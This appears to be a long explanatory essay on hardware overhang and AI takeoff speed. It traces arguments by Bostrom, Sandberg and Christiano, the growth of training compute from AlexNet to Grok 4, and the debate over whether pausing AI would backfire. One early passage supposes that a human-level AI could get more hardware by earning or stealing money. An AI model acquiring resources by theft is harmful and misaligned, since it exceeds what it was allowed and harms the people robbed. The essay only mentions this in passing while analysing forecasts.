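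Bostrom was also less keen than Sandberg on hurrying brain emulation. Both thought that work on emulation might help people build AI without emulating a brain. Sandberg welcomed this because such AI would come early and have little spare hardware. Bostrom expected it to use some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person, and thought this would probably be bad. Even if emulation succeeded, a second transition, from emulations to AI, might follow. It should be less explosive, since emulations would already be numerous and fast, but Bostrom found it unclear whether two transitions would be safer than one.

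Two of Bostrom's objections to faster hardware are in tension. One is that developers could build AI sooner by brute force, using extra hardware in place of better software, and end up with AI that nobody understands. The other is that a hardware surplus could make AI arrive suddenly. But if brute force works, the first human-level AI needs most of the hardware its developers can get, which leaves little for copies. A large surplus builds up only if extra hardware is of limited use until the right software exists. Faster chips could be bad either way, but the main worry depends on whether brute force works.

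### Whether any surplus would be left

Members of the reading group had raised a similar problem in October 2014, in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*. In the post's summary of Bostrom's "content overhang", a smart AI reads the whole internet quickly and becomes much better. One commenter asked why such an AI would not have read most of it already, while learning to read. The same question applies to hardware. If hardware is cheap, helpful and partly able to replace good software, a project would surely be using a lot of it long before its AI reached human level. An AI does not need human-level intelligence to benefit from either resource, so the commenter would have been surprised to find them unused.

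Someone replied that the AI's ability to use these resources might jump. Perhaps an AI below human level cannot read at all, or the correct algorithm is so different from existing methods that it does nothing until it suddenly works. But the same person acknowledged that the jump would then need another explanation, because spare hardware can make a jump bigger but cannot cause one.

The reply also suggested that a human-level AI could get more hardware by earning or stealing money. That would matter if a handful of people had built the AI in a basement, but a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have as much hardware as it could use.

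Another commenter thought the timing did not matter. If an AI already reads extremely fast and runs on a great deal of hardware but reasons badly, it will be better than a person overall once its reasoning reaches human level, because it keeps its other advantages. On this account, AI could pass humans abruptly even if developers had used every available chip for years. However, it would have been powerful and probably useful for some time before that, so people would have had some warning.

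Another commenter called Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak, arguing that overhangs of hardware and text had probably been used up already and could give only a single boost in any case. Hardware would probably keep improving, but that would help any software project, so it was no reason to expect AI to be different. The case then had to rest on a huge increase in the effort going into AI, including the AI's own, and Bostrom had not said how large that increase would be.

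The post illustrates how small such feedback can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of their time, and its next improvement comes very slightly sooner. The AI would have to do most of its own development work before the feedback became strong.

However, the claim that the surplus would be gone assumes that an AI needs all the hardware used to create it in order to run. If training takes much more computing than running a copy, as in the earlier example of the developer with 100,000 chips, a project can use every chip it owns for training and still have room for thousands of copies when training ends. The commenters' point is therefore a much stronger argument against a surplus of hardware that sits idle before human-level AI arrives than against one that appears when a training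 run finishes.

### A slightly worse system comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general reason to expect gradual change. He argued that it is usually easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to do the thing itself. If many people are trying to build a very powerful AI, somebody will therefore build a slightly less powerful one first, which will already transform the world almost as much.

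Competition makes this more likely. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would probably have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on a merely transformative AI and earn enormous profits for six months.

"Slow" in Christiano's sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. World output now grows by a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

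On the day Christiano's essay appeared, Grace (2018) wrote on the AI Impacts website that she was also sceptical about sudden takeoff. She had collected arguments for it but had not yet found any of them compelling. But many people who had thought about the question gave it a substantial probability, so she suspected that she was missing something and asked readers to send in better arguments.

### One insight or many

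In a 2019 exchange on a web forum, a participant applied reasoning similar to that in Christiano's essay to hardware overhang, which the essay did not discuss. The participant argued that an AI with slightly worse algorithms or less training data should come before any AI that becomes very capable by using spare hardware. The earlier AI would use the same hardware and reach a somewhat lower level of capability, so capabilities would rise in steps, with no sudden jump.

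The participant contrasted this with an AI that breaks into other computers. Hacking might have a threshold, because an AI just good enough to break in could use those machines to break into more, but spare hardware alone did not seem to have one.

Another participant replied that the threshold is the conceptual breakthrough that makes the hardware usable. An earlier AI built before that breakthrough would lack the crucial idea and could not use the surplus, while one built after it would itself be the AI that jumps ahead of everything that came before.

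The reply works if there is one such breakthrough and it makes a very large difference. How large can be put in numbers. Suppose that just before the last improvement in software, one human-level AI would need four times as much hardware as the project has. The number of copies the project can run afterwards is then:

Copies at the start = efficiency gain from the last improvement ÷ 4

A fourfold improvement in the software's efficiency lets the project run one copy with nothing to spare. A 64-fold improvement allows 16 copies, and a 4,096-fold improvement allows 1,024. A breakthrough can therefore be essential and still leave almost no surplus if the first program to use it is inefficient. The two sides disagree about how much of the progress comes in the last step.

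Alexander describes the wider dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano in much the same way. Yudkowsky thought powerful AI would need a "secret sauce," as the first aeroplane did, since the Wright brothers did not succeed by giving an earlier, failed plane four times the wingspan. Christiano thought companies look so hard for profitable improvements that they will not leave a large one unused for long. Alexander uses "overhang" here for any ability that designers could easily add but have not, which includes much more than hardware.

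They argued at length about chimpanzees and humans. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could bring large gains in those abilities. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales will shoot up once it creates one, but few companies make that mistake. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to overlook such gains.

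This seems a good reason to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight, and Alexander found it persuasive. It does not show that the effects of AI progress must be smooth. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, its makers publish a paper in a minor journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The rate of improvement is the same, but most people would notice only the last step.

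If Christiano is right, developers in the years before human-level AI should profit from spending more and more on hardware for systems still clearly below human level. If everything depends on one missing idea, such spending should earn them much less. But even heavy, profitable spending would not rule out a late breakthrough, which would have far more hardware to run on after years of such investment.

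## How frontier training took up the available hardware

In 2012 AI researchers borrowed hardware that other people had paid for, and by 2026 AI companies were ordering more chips than factories could make. For most of that time their systems were well below human level, so developers found uses for extra hardware long before the software was finished, as Christiano's argument suggests they would. It is less clear that training "used up" the hardware, because even the largest runs have needed only a small part of what the world owned.

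### From gaming cards to supercomputers

The change began with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Drawing a scene and training a neural network both involve doing the same simple calculations on many pieces of data at once. AI researchers rarely used GPUs before 2012, when a University of Toronto team used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. AlexNet easily won the field's main competition that year.

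The appendix to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) shows how much computation this took. Each card could do at most 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Training lasted five to six days, and OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at about a third of their top speed:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.33 × 475,000 seconds ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Counting the operations in the network's design gave nearly the same figure.

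Over the next five years or so, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI calculated that it doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Later growth was slower. Counts that run to 2022 show a doubling every 5.7 months, and Epoch AI puts the doubling time since 2020 at 5.2 months.

At first, developers could not have used much more hardware even if they had it. Until 2014, most notable results came from one to eight GPUs, because few researchers had the tools to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, the biggest projects used 10 to 100. They usually gave each chip a different batch of examples and combined the results, but beyond a certain point more chips added little. Developers could use more chips once researchers found ways to use much larger batches or to train many candidate networks in parallel, and chip makers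 produced faster connections and chips designed for AI.

There was a hardware surplus in these years, partly because developers lacked the software to use it. They took up the surplus in stages. Each stage produced better systems for recognising images, translating text or playing games, but none led to anything like a sudden takeoff.

Money was not yet a serious limit either. In 2018 the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on all hardware. OpenAI concluded that the absolute limits were far away and that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon.

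In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argued from the history of AI that researchers tend to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while and then stops helping. In the long run, they lose to people who use general methods that improve with more computation, mainly search and learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought researchers kept making this mistake because computing power changes little during a single project, so they plan as if it will stay the same.

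If Sutton is right, the most important AI software is the kind that can use a lot of hardware, which should leave less hardware spare. But his history also includes something like small overhangs. Computer Go researchers spent years trying to avoid heavy search, and the methods that worked in chess took another twenty years to succeed in Go. When researchers switch to an approach that uses the available hardware, progress can be abrupt.

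The essay is under two pages long, has no measurements, and covers only cases where using more computation worked best. Human ingenuity sometimes does very well too. On Bixby's planning problem, better algorithms gave a 43,000-fold speedup on the same machine.

### Scaling laws

Sutton gave developers a reason to expect that more computing power would eventually help, and scaling laws let them estimate how much it would help their next model.

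A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources its developers put in. For language models, the usual measure of performance is the loss, a number that gets lower as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that, if neither the size of the model nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a simple curve:

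L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

These returns diminish steeply but predictably. A developer can train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate the loss of a model 100 times as expensive before paying to train it. Without such a curve, the developer would start a very large training run without knowing whether the extra hardware would improve the model at all.

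The formula does not predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, or what customers will pay for it. The first strong evidence about this came from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, and it could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, says that most people, including its author, had expected the benefits of size to fade by then.

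In 2022 a team at Google's DeepMind revised the earlier advice on using training compute, finding that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in about equal proportion. A developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, did better than its Gopher, with 280 billion, using roughly the same training compute.

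The new recipe produced better models at a quarter of the size. Each took about a quarter of the compute to run, so the same chips could run about four times as many copies.

Scaling laws matter to the overhang argument because they describe steady returns with no threshold. In the classical story, extra hardware does little for AI until somebody has the decisive idea. But extra hardware improved language models at every size developers tried, so developers had a reason to buy it long before their models could match people.

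### Money to spare in 2020

Soon after GPT-3 appeared, a web forum post argued that AI was already in an overhang. Its author estimated that training GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, and any of them could have paid $1 billion for a model 100 times as large. The author expected GPT-3 to prompt projects of that size within months, and thought the industry could plausibly manage a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the very near term.

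This was an overhang in what later became the training sense, but it consisted mostly of money, and by the post's own figures chips were much less plentiful. GPT-3 took about 500 GPU-years, or $5 million worth of GPUs running for a year. The author put this at about 1% of what Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold to data centres in a quarter, so a run 100 times as large would have taken a full quarter's sales. One company could perhaps have bought that many GPUs, but the author acknowledged that several companies trying at once might exhaust the supply, and that factories would need more than a few months to expand.

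There were also technical doubts. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that the trend it reported would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which was less than three times GPT-3's training compute. Nobody knew whether half a million GPUs could work together to train one model.

The forecast was wrong about the timing. Nine months later no company had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase, and the author called the post "shrill" and said reality had undershot it. The budgets existed, but persuading the people who controlled them had proved much harder than expected. A commenter had suggested that they were hard to persuade because Google's main AI group wanted results it could use in products, while DeepMind's leaders believed they would have to work out the parts of a mind one by one. Neither group put much faith in scaling at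 the time, though both had moved a long way towards it by 2022.

The post was right about what companies could afford. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 300 times as much as GPT-3. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 and nearly 600 times the point where the scaling trend had seemed likely to fail. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus supercomputer contained 200,000 chips, and its hardware had cost about $7 billion.

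The money therefore arrived over five years, although in principle it could have arrived in one. This is some evidence that developers don't always close such a gap as soon as they can, but it is weaker evidence about a situation in which everyone already believes in scaling.

### What the growth was made of

At Epoch AI's latest rates, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and computing per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for one quarter. The periods differ slightly, since the figure for computing per dollar starts in 2023 and the one for training compute in 2020.

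The same growth is also the product of increases in the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of runs. The speed of a single chip at AI work has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the fivefold annual growth by these two factors, 5 ÷ (1.6 × 1.4), leaves growth of about 2.2-fold a year in the number of chips.

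| Part of the growth | Increase per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 2.2-fold | 50% |
| Faster chips | 1.6-fold | 29% |
| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 21% |

The shares are approximate. Epoch AI directly estimated the contribution of chip numbers at 48% for models among the five largest of their time and 40% for those among the ten largest. It puts the contribution of longer training runs since 2018 at about a third, which is higher than the table's figure but covers an earlier period. A longer run on the same chips also costs more, so the growth in spending already includes that cost.

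Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and must train it with whatever technology exists at the start. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the result of a run lasting L years is proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which combine to 4.05-fold. Then g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs should reach that length around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers who want compute to keep growing fivefold a year will need to add chips faster. The limit is soft because developers may be able to add new chips or change methods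 partway through a run.

### The largest run and the world's hardware

Comparing the largest training runs with the computing power that existed at the time can test whether training used up the hardware. Good totals exist only for recent years, so comparisons for earlier years use whatever measure is available.

AlexNet took 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. Late that year the fastest supercomputer in the world was Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which managed about 1.76 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on a standard test:

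5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.76 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 28 seconds

Training AlexNet used a negligible share of the world's computing power. One government computer could in principle have done the whole calculation in half a minute, although the software of the time could not have spread the training across its processors.

The 2020 post's estimate for GPT-3, 1% of one quarter's Nvidia sales, is equivalent to 0.25% of a year's sales. The installed stock also included chips sold in earlier years, so GPT-3's share of it was even smaller.

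Grok 4 allows a better comparison. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, the unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit is based on the top speed in each chip's specifications and ignores differences in memory and networking. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at most, and perhaps 30% of that in real training. If Grok 4's training lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it needed:

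5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 193,000 H100-equivalents

The 100 days are an assumption, but the answer is close to the size of Colossus. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's running AI chips amounted to 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after roughly tripling that year. There were probably about 9 million when xAI released Grok 4 in the middle of the year, so the run used around 2% of the world's AI computing power while it lasted.

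| Training run | Training compute | Compared with | Size of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Titan, the fastest supercomputer | 28 seconds of its time |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | A year of Nvidia's data-centre sales | About 0.25% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | AI chips running in mid-2025 | About 2% for 100 days |

The share does not seem to have risen much since. One unofficial estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days by the same arithmetic. If the world's stock has tripled again this year, as Epoch AI expected in May, about 28 million H100-equivalents were running by the middle of 2026, and the share would still be just under 2%. Both the compute estimate and the figure for the world's stock are rough.

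The largest training run has grown a billionfold since AlexNet but still uses only about one in fifty AI chips, so training has not literally used up the available hardware.

### What one developer can use

A developer uses much more compute across its whole operation than in its largest training run. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its compute in 2025 went to serving around a billion users, and the other half went to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

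Suppose OpenAI had put every one of those chips into a single training run for 100 days:

1.7 million × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about nine times Grok 4's training compute, so by this measure OpenAI had a training overhang of nearly one order of magnitude. To use it, the company would have had to cut off its customers, stop its experiments and coordinate chips in many separate data centres. It would also have had to keep paying rent on nearly all of those chips with no sales. More realistically, a developer would use its overhang gradually. Epoch AI has pointed out that if the supply of chips slows, developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work.

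OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the estimated 16 million in operation. That estimate assumes new chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running and the share was 51%. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and other kinds of AI. Meta, for example, uses many chips to choose what people see on Instagram.

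So the five best-equipped developers could in principle double or triple their computing power by outbidding everyone else, and they were already starting to do so. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their chips every year while the total stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world built new chips.

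### Chips built to order

Classical takeoff theorists imagined that AI researchers would succeed only after the world was full of computers that people had bought for other reasons. That fits 2012 well, because gamers had paid for the development of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet, and those cards would have existed even if AI had never worked.

By 2026, most of the relevant hardware had been built because AI worked. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023. In the first nine months of the financial year that began in early 2025, it was $131.4 billion, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

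This stock has also grown so quickly that chips from the latest two years make up most of it, whereas an idle reserve would build up over decades. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. Older chips remain useful for other work, but a stockpile would soon lose much of its value for training frontier models.

The world still has plenty of general-purpose computing power in phones, laptops and office servers, but most of it is poorly suited to training, which needs fast memory and very fast connections between chips. Chip factories are a more useful reserve. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, but more than 90% of the specialised memory and of the packaging that joins memory and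 logic together. Taking over production lines that now make phone processors would therefore not yield many more AI chips until the memory and packaging firms had expanded too.

### Shortages in 2026

Rental prices suggest that little AI hardware was standing idle in early 2026, since a large surplus would have made it cheap to rent. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to use its data centres, more than Anthropic had spent on all its computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that demand for the output of AI models was growing about tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, though the estimate of current demand spans a factor of 20.

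Supply has also grown very fast. Shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That one quarter's shipments exceed OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Counting operations per second may understate the growth, because the world's capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

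TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the memory these chips use, and one company in the Netherlands makes the most complex machines in the chip factories. Expanding production at any one of these companies achieves little unless the others expand too.

Each chip draws about 1,000 watts of electricity, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. Sites that draw a gigawatt take about two years to build.

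As projects get larger, the slowest step gets slower. Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait at different levels of investment:

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
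| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of delay, though there are exceptions such as xAI, which finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI expected these delays and investors' caution to slow the growth of computing power at AI companies. The slowdown was not yet obvious in 2026, when OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing, three times as much as the year before.

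Money is closer to being a limit than it was in 2020. A single company could once have paid for a hundredfold increase out of its ordinary budget. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so increasing it a hundredfold would take roughly everything the world produces.

### The classical argument after 2012

Extra hardware has proved useful to AI even without the decisive software, contrary to the classical assumption. Developers made better systems with more hardware every year, and customers paid for systems that still made elementary mistakes. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The commenters in 2014 who doubted that spare hardware would lie unused were right.

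Companies build today's AI chips because they expect to earn money from AI. If progress stopped and customers lost interest, orders would probably fall. The assumption that hardware keeps accumulating whether or not AI succeeds was true of gaming cards and office computers, but it also needs changing for AI chips.

Shulman and Sandberg predicted a sudden takeoff only if software arrived late. Steady returns from scaling suggest that this condition has not held for the AI that developers have built so far, but they don't show what would happen if someone discovered a far more efficient method. The classical premises that an AI can do more with more hardware, and that anyone with enough chips can copy it, are as plausible as they were in 2010.

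High demand for chips does not rule out this possibility either, because companies that own or rent chips can change what they run on them almost immediately. A team that made such a discovery in 2012 might have had two gaming cards to run it on, while a team at OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

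## The argument turned against a pause

In 2010 Sandberg advised developing the software early, while hardware was still scarce. By 2023 people were using similar reasoning against proposals to slow AI down. If a pause would let surplus hardware build up, they argued, it might be safer to keep training. But Christiano, who had made the argument and put numbers on it, thought faster progress was probably harmful.

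### How overhang entered the debate

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked why people who feared that AI would destroy humanity so rarely considered slowing it down. Some had told her that fast progress now would be safer, and she listed three arguments for this. First, fast progress now may make progress smoother, which makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead and gives people a more accurate idea of what AI can do. Second, safety research may work better on more advanced AI, so developers who can slow down only for a limited time should do it later. Third, if something like the money available for hardware grows at its own pace, spending it sooner means slower progress later. Powerful AI would arrive on the same date either way, but people would have longer to study AI that was close to it.

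The point about money is essentially the overhang argument, although Grace did not call it that. She thought all these arguments could go either way, and she knew of no decisive analysis. She tentatively thought slowing down was a good idea. She argued that slowing a dangerous technology makes sense on most views of the world, while rushing it makes sense only if some quite specific theory is right.

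In early 2023, Christiano defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Critics said the method had made AI more useful and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that holding back such an improvement creates an overhang, because people underestimate AI for a while and progress is more abrupt once they see what it can do. He also thought that slowing the growth of training runs would make growth faster later, because it would start from a lower level of spending. He would much rather that the training run for world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion.

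The AI company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that no clear line separates using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. It added that if every safety researcher speeds AI up a little to use up an overhang, the combined speedup soon becomes large.

In a comment on Conjecture's post, Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because better chips, new investment and the training of researchers also take time. People would lose a year now and regain half a year later, which comes out even if a year close to powerful AI is twice as useful as a year now. In his view, faster progress had been good until about GPT-3 and was now probably harmful, though less harmful than people assumed. He added that he might well later decide he had been wrong if really good safety work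 turned out to need more advanced systems.

OpenAI published its own version of the argument in February 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends a gradual transition in which the company releases a series of increasingly powerful models and learns from each. It says many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. They thought shorter timelines would probably mean "less of a compute overhang", and therefore a slower takeoff, and coordination seemed easier on a short timescale.

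The footnote puzzled some readers. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's statement, one commenter pointed out that companies could still greatly increase their spending on training, so AGI that came very soon would arrive when the overhang was large. Another explained what OpenAI had probably meant. If people put off work on AGI for ten years, hardware might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop, whereas AGI built now would need an enormous amount of computing. The first commenter meant "overhang" in the training sense, and the second used it in the classical sense.

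OpenAI still thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the leading ones might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of training compute. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted the suggestion about compute and said the time for such a limit had come. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed within about a week, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of Conjecture.

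The letter's signatories wanted developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and research to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to understand. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. They also wanted oversight of large pools of computing power, but did not ask chip makers to stop improving chips.

That September, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) made overhang one of her main objections to a pause. She argued that a pause would also harm alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), because researchers could test ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. She also argued that it would drive AI work underground or into less careful countries. For most of the essay, she assumed that only some countries would pause.

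### The argument in steps

Put together, the case against a pause runs as follows:

1. During a pause, hardware keeps getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. The pause ends suddenly.
3. Developers then use everything that has accumulated, and AI becomes much more capable in a short time.
4. Without the pause, developers would have used new hardware and methods as they arrived, so AI would have improved in smaller steps.
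5. A jump is worse for safety than steady progress, because safety researchers and society learn most from successive models.
6. Therefore a pause makes AI more dangerous, unless the time it gains is worth more than the learning it costs.

The argument is strongest if developers fully catch up after a pause. Suppose that without a pause they would produce a new generation of AI every year, and that generation 8 will be dangerous. If they pause for four years at generation 0 and then go straight to generation 4, they will still reach generation 8 in year 8. The pause will not have delayed the danger, and nobody will have had a chance to study generations 1 to 3.

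With partial catch-up, the pause does delay dangerous AI, but by less than its own length. Suppose a one-year pause delays it by *d* years, where *d* is 0 if catch-up is complete and 1 if there is none. People gain a year with today's AI and lose 1 − *d* years with more advanced AI. If a later year is worth *r* times as much for safety as a year now, then:

Net gain, in present years = 1 − *r* × (1 − *d*)

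With Christiano's figure of half a year, the pause does harm if later years are worth more than twice as much as earlier ones. If the pause delays dangerous AI by 0.8 years, it does harm only if later years are worth more than five times as much. Stein-Perlman, on the AI Impacts blog, thought progress would partly catch up after a pause, but did not know by how much. The value of *r* is just as uncertain. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, but he expected the average difference to be smaller.

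### What improves during a pause

According to Belrose, most proposals leave hardware out because chips have so many other uses that a ban on improving them would be much harder to pass. She assumed that GPU price-performance would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI hardware would offer 16 times as much performance per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

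These periods are far longer than the six months in the open letter. At the same rate, computing per dollar rises only 15% in six months, or 22% at the faster rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The letter asked for "at least" six months, so the pause could have been longer, but a short one could not create much of an overhang through cheaper chips alone.

Hardware might also improve more slowly if AI companies stopped training larger models. In an online debate about pauses, one participant asked why Nvidia would ignore expected demand from AI labs when making its plans. That demand matters more now that most of the relevant chips are built for AI. But the labs would still need chips to run their existing models for customers, so a pause on training alone would not remove all the demand.

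Better methods could add more to the overhang than better chips, depending on what the pause covers. If a rule stopped nearly all AI research, the overhang would grow mainly through hardware. If it stopped only the largest training runs, researchers could keep improving algorithms in smaller experiments. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain a year, six months of work would cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third, although researchers might find improvements more slowly without large runs to test them on.

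AI agents have made this easier. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents still needed human help with more than half of the completed tasks that took them four to eight hours. But a ban on training larger models would not by itself stop existing models from helping researchers find better methods.

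Belrose pointed out that existing models would improve during a pause too, because cheaper computing lets a model produce many ideas, compare them and check its work before it answers. She saw this as a way for a pause to fail. These improvements would also make the jump after the pause smaller, since AI would already be more capable and people would have had time to get used to it.

### When the pause ends

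A pause could end gradually, with a limit on training that rises a little each year. Belrose replied that the hardware available for legal training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. By her figures, if a ten-year pause ended over five years, hardware would improve 64-fold over the full fifteen. Developers would get that whole gain in the last five years, when they would normally have got a fourfold gain, so the hardware available to them would double every 10 months instead of every 30.

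The compute used in frontier training runs has recently doubled about every five months, mostly because developers spent more. A doubling every 10 months would be slower, so someone who considers recent progress safe would have little reason to fear a phase-out at that speed, as long as the limit applied to total compute and developers could not increase their spending as well.

Belrose doubted that a pause would be phased out carefully. She expected it to become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research. If other countries kept developing AI, they would gradually catch up, and the countries that had paused would come under pressure to lift their restrictions quickly.

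In the comments, another contributor to the same week of debate accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. The critic wrote that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove all limits, and that a pause was supposed to give governments time to agree on lasting international rules that would let developers build a powerful system once they had shown it was safe. She answered that governments were very unlikely to agree, so the result would be a pause with too few members or no pause at all.

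She opposed a pause that covered the whole world less because of overhang than because she worried that the institutions needed to enforce it would lead to permanent tyranny. In the comments, she put the chance of that at roughly 30–40% if the pause worked. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1–2%. People who think alignment is much more likely to fail would expect more benefit from a delay, so they could accept her reasoning about hardware and still favour a pause.

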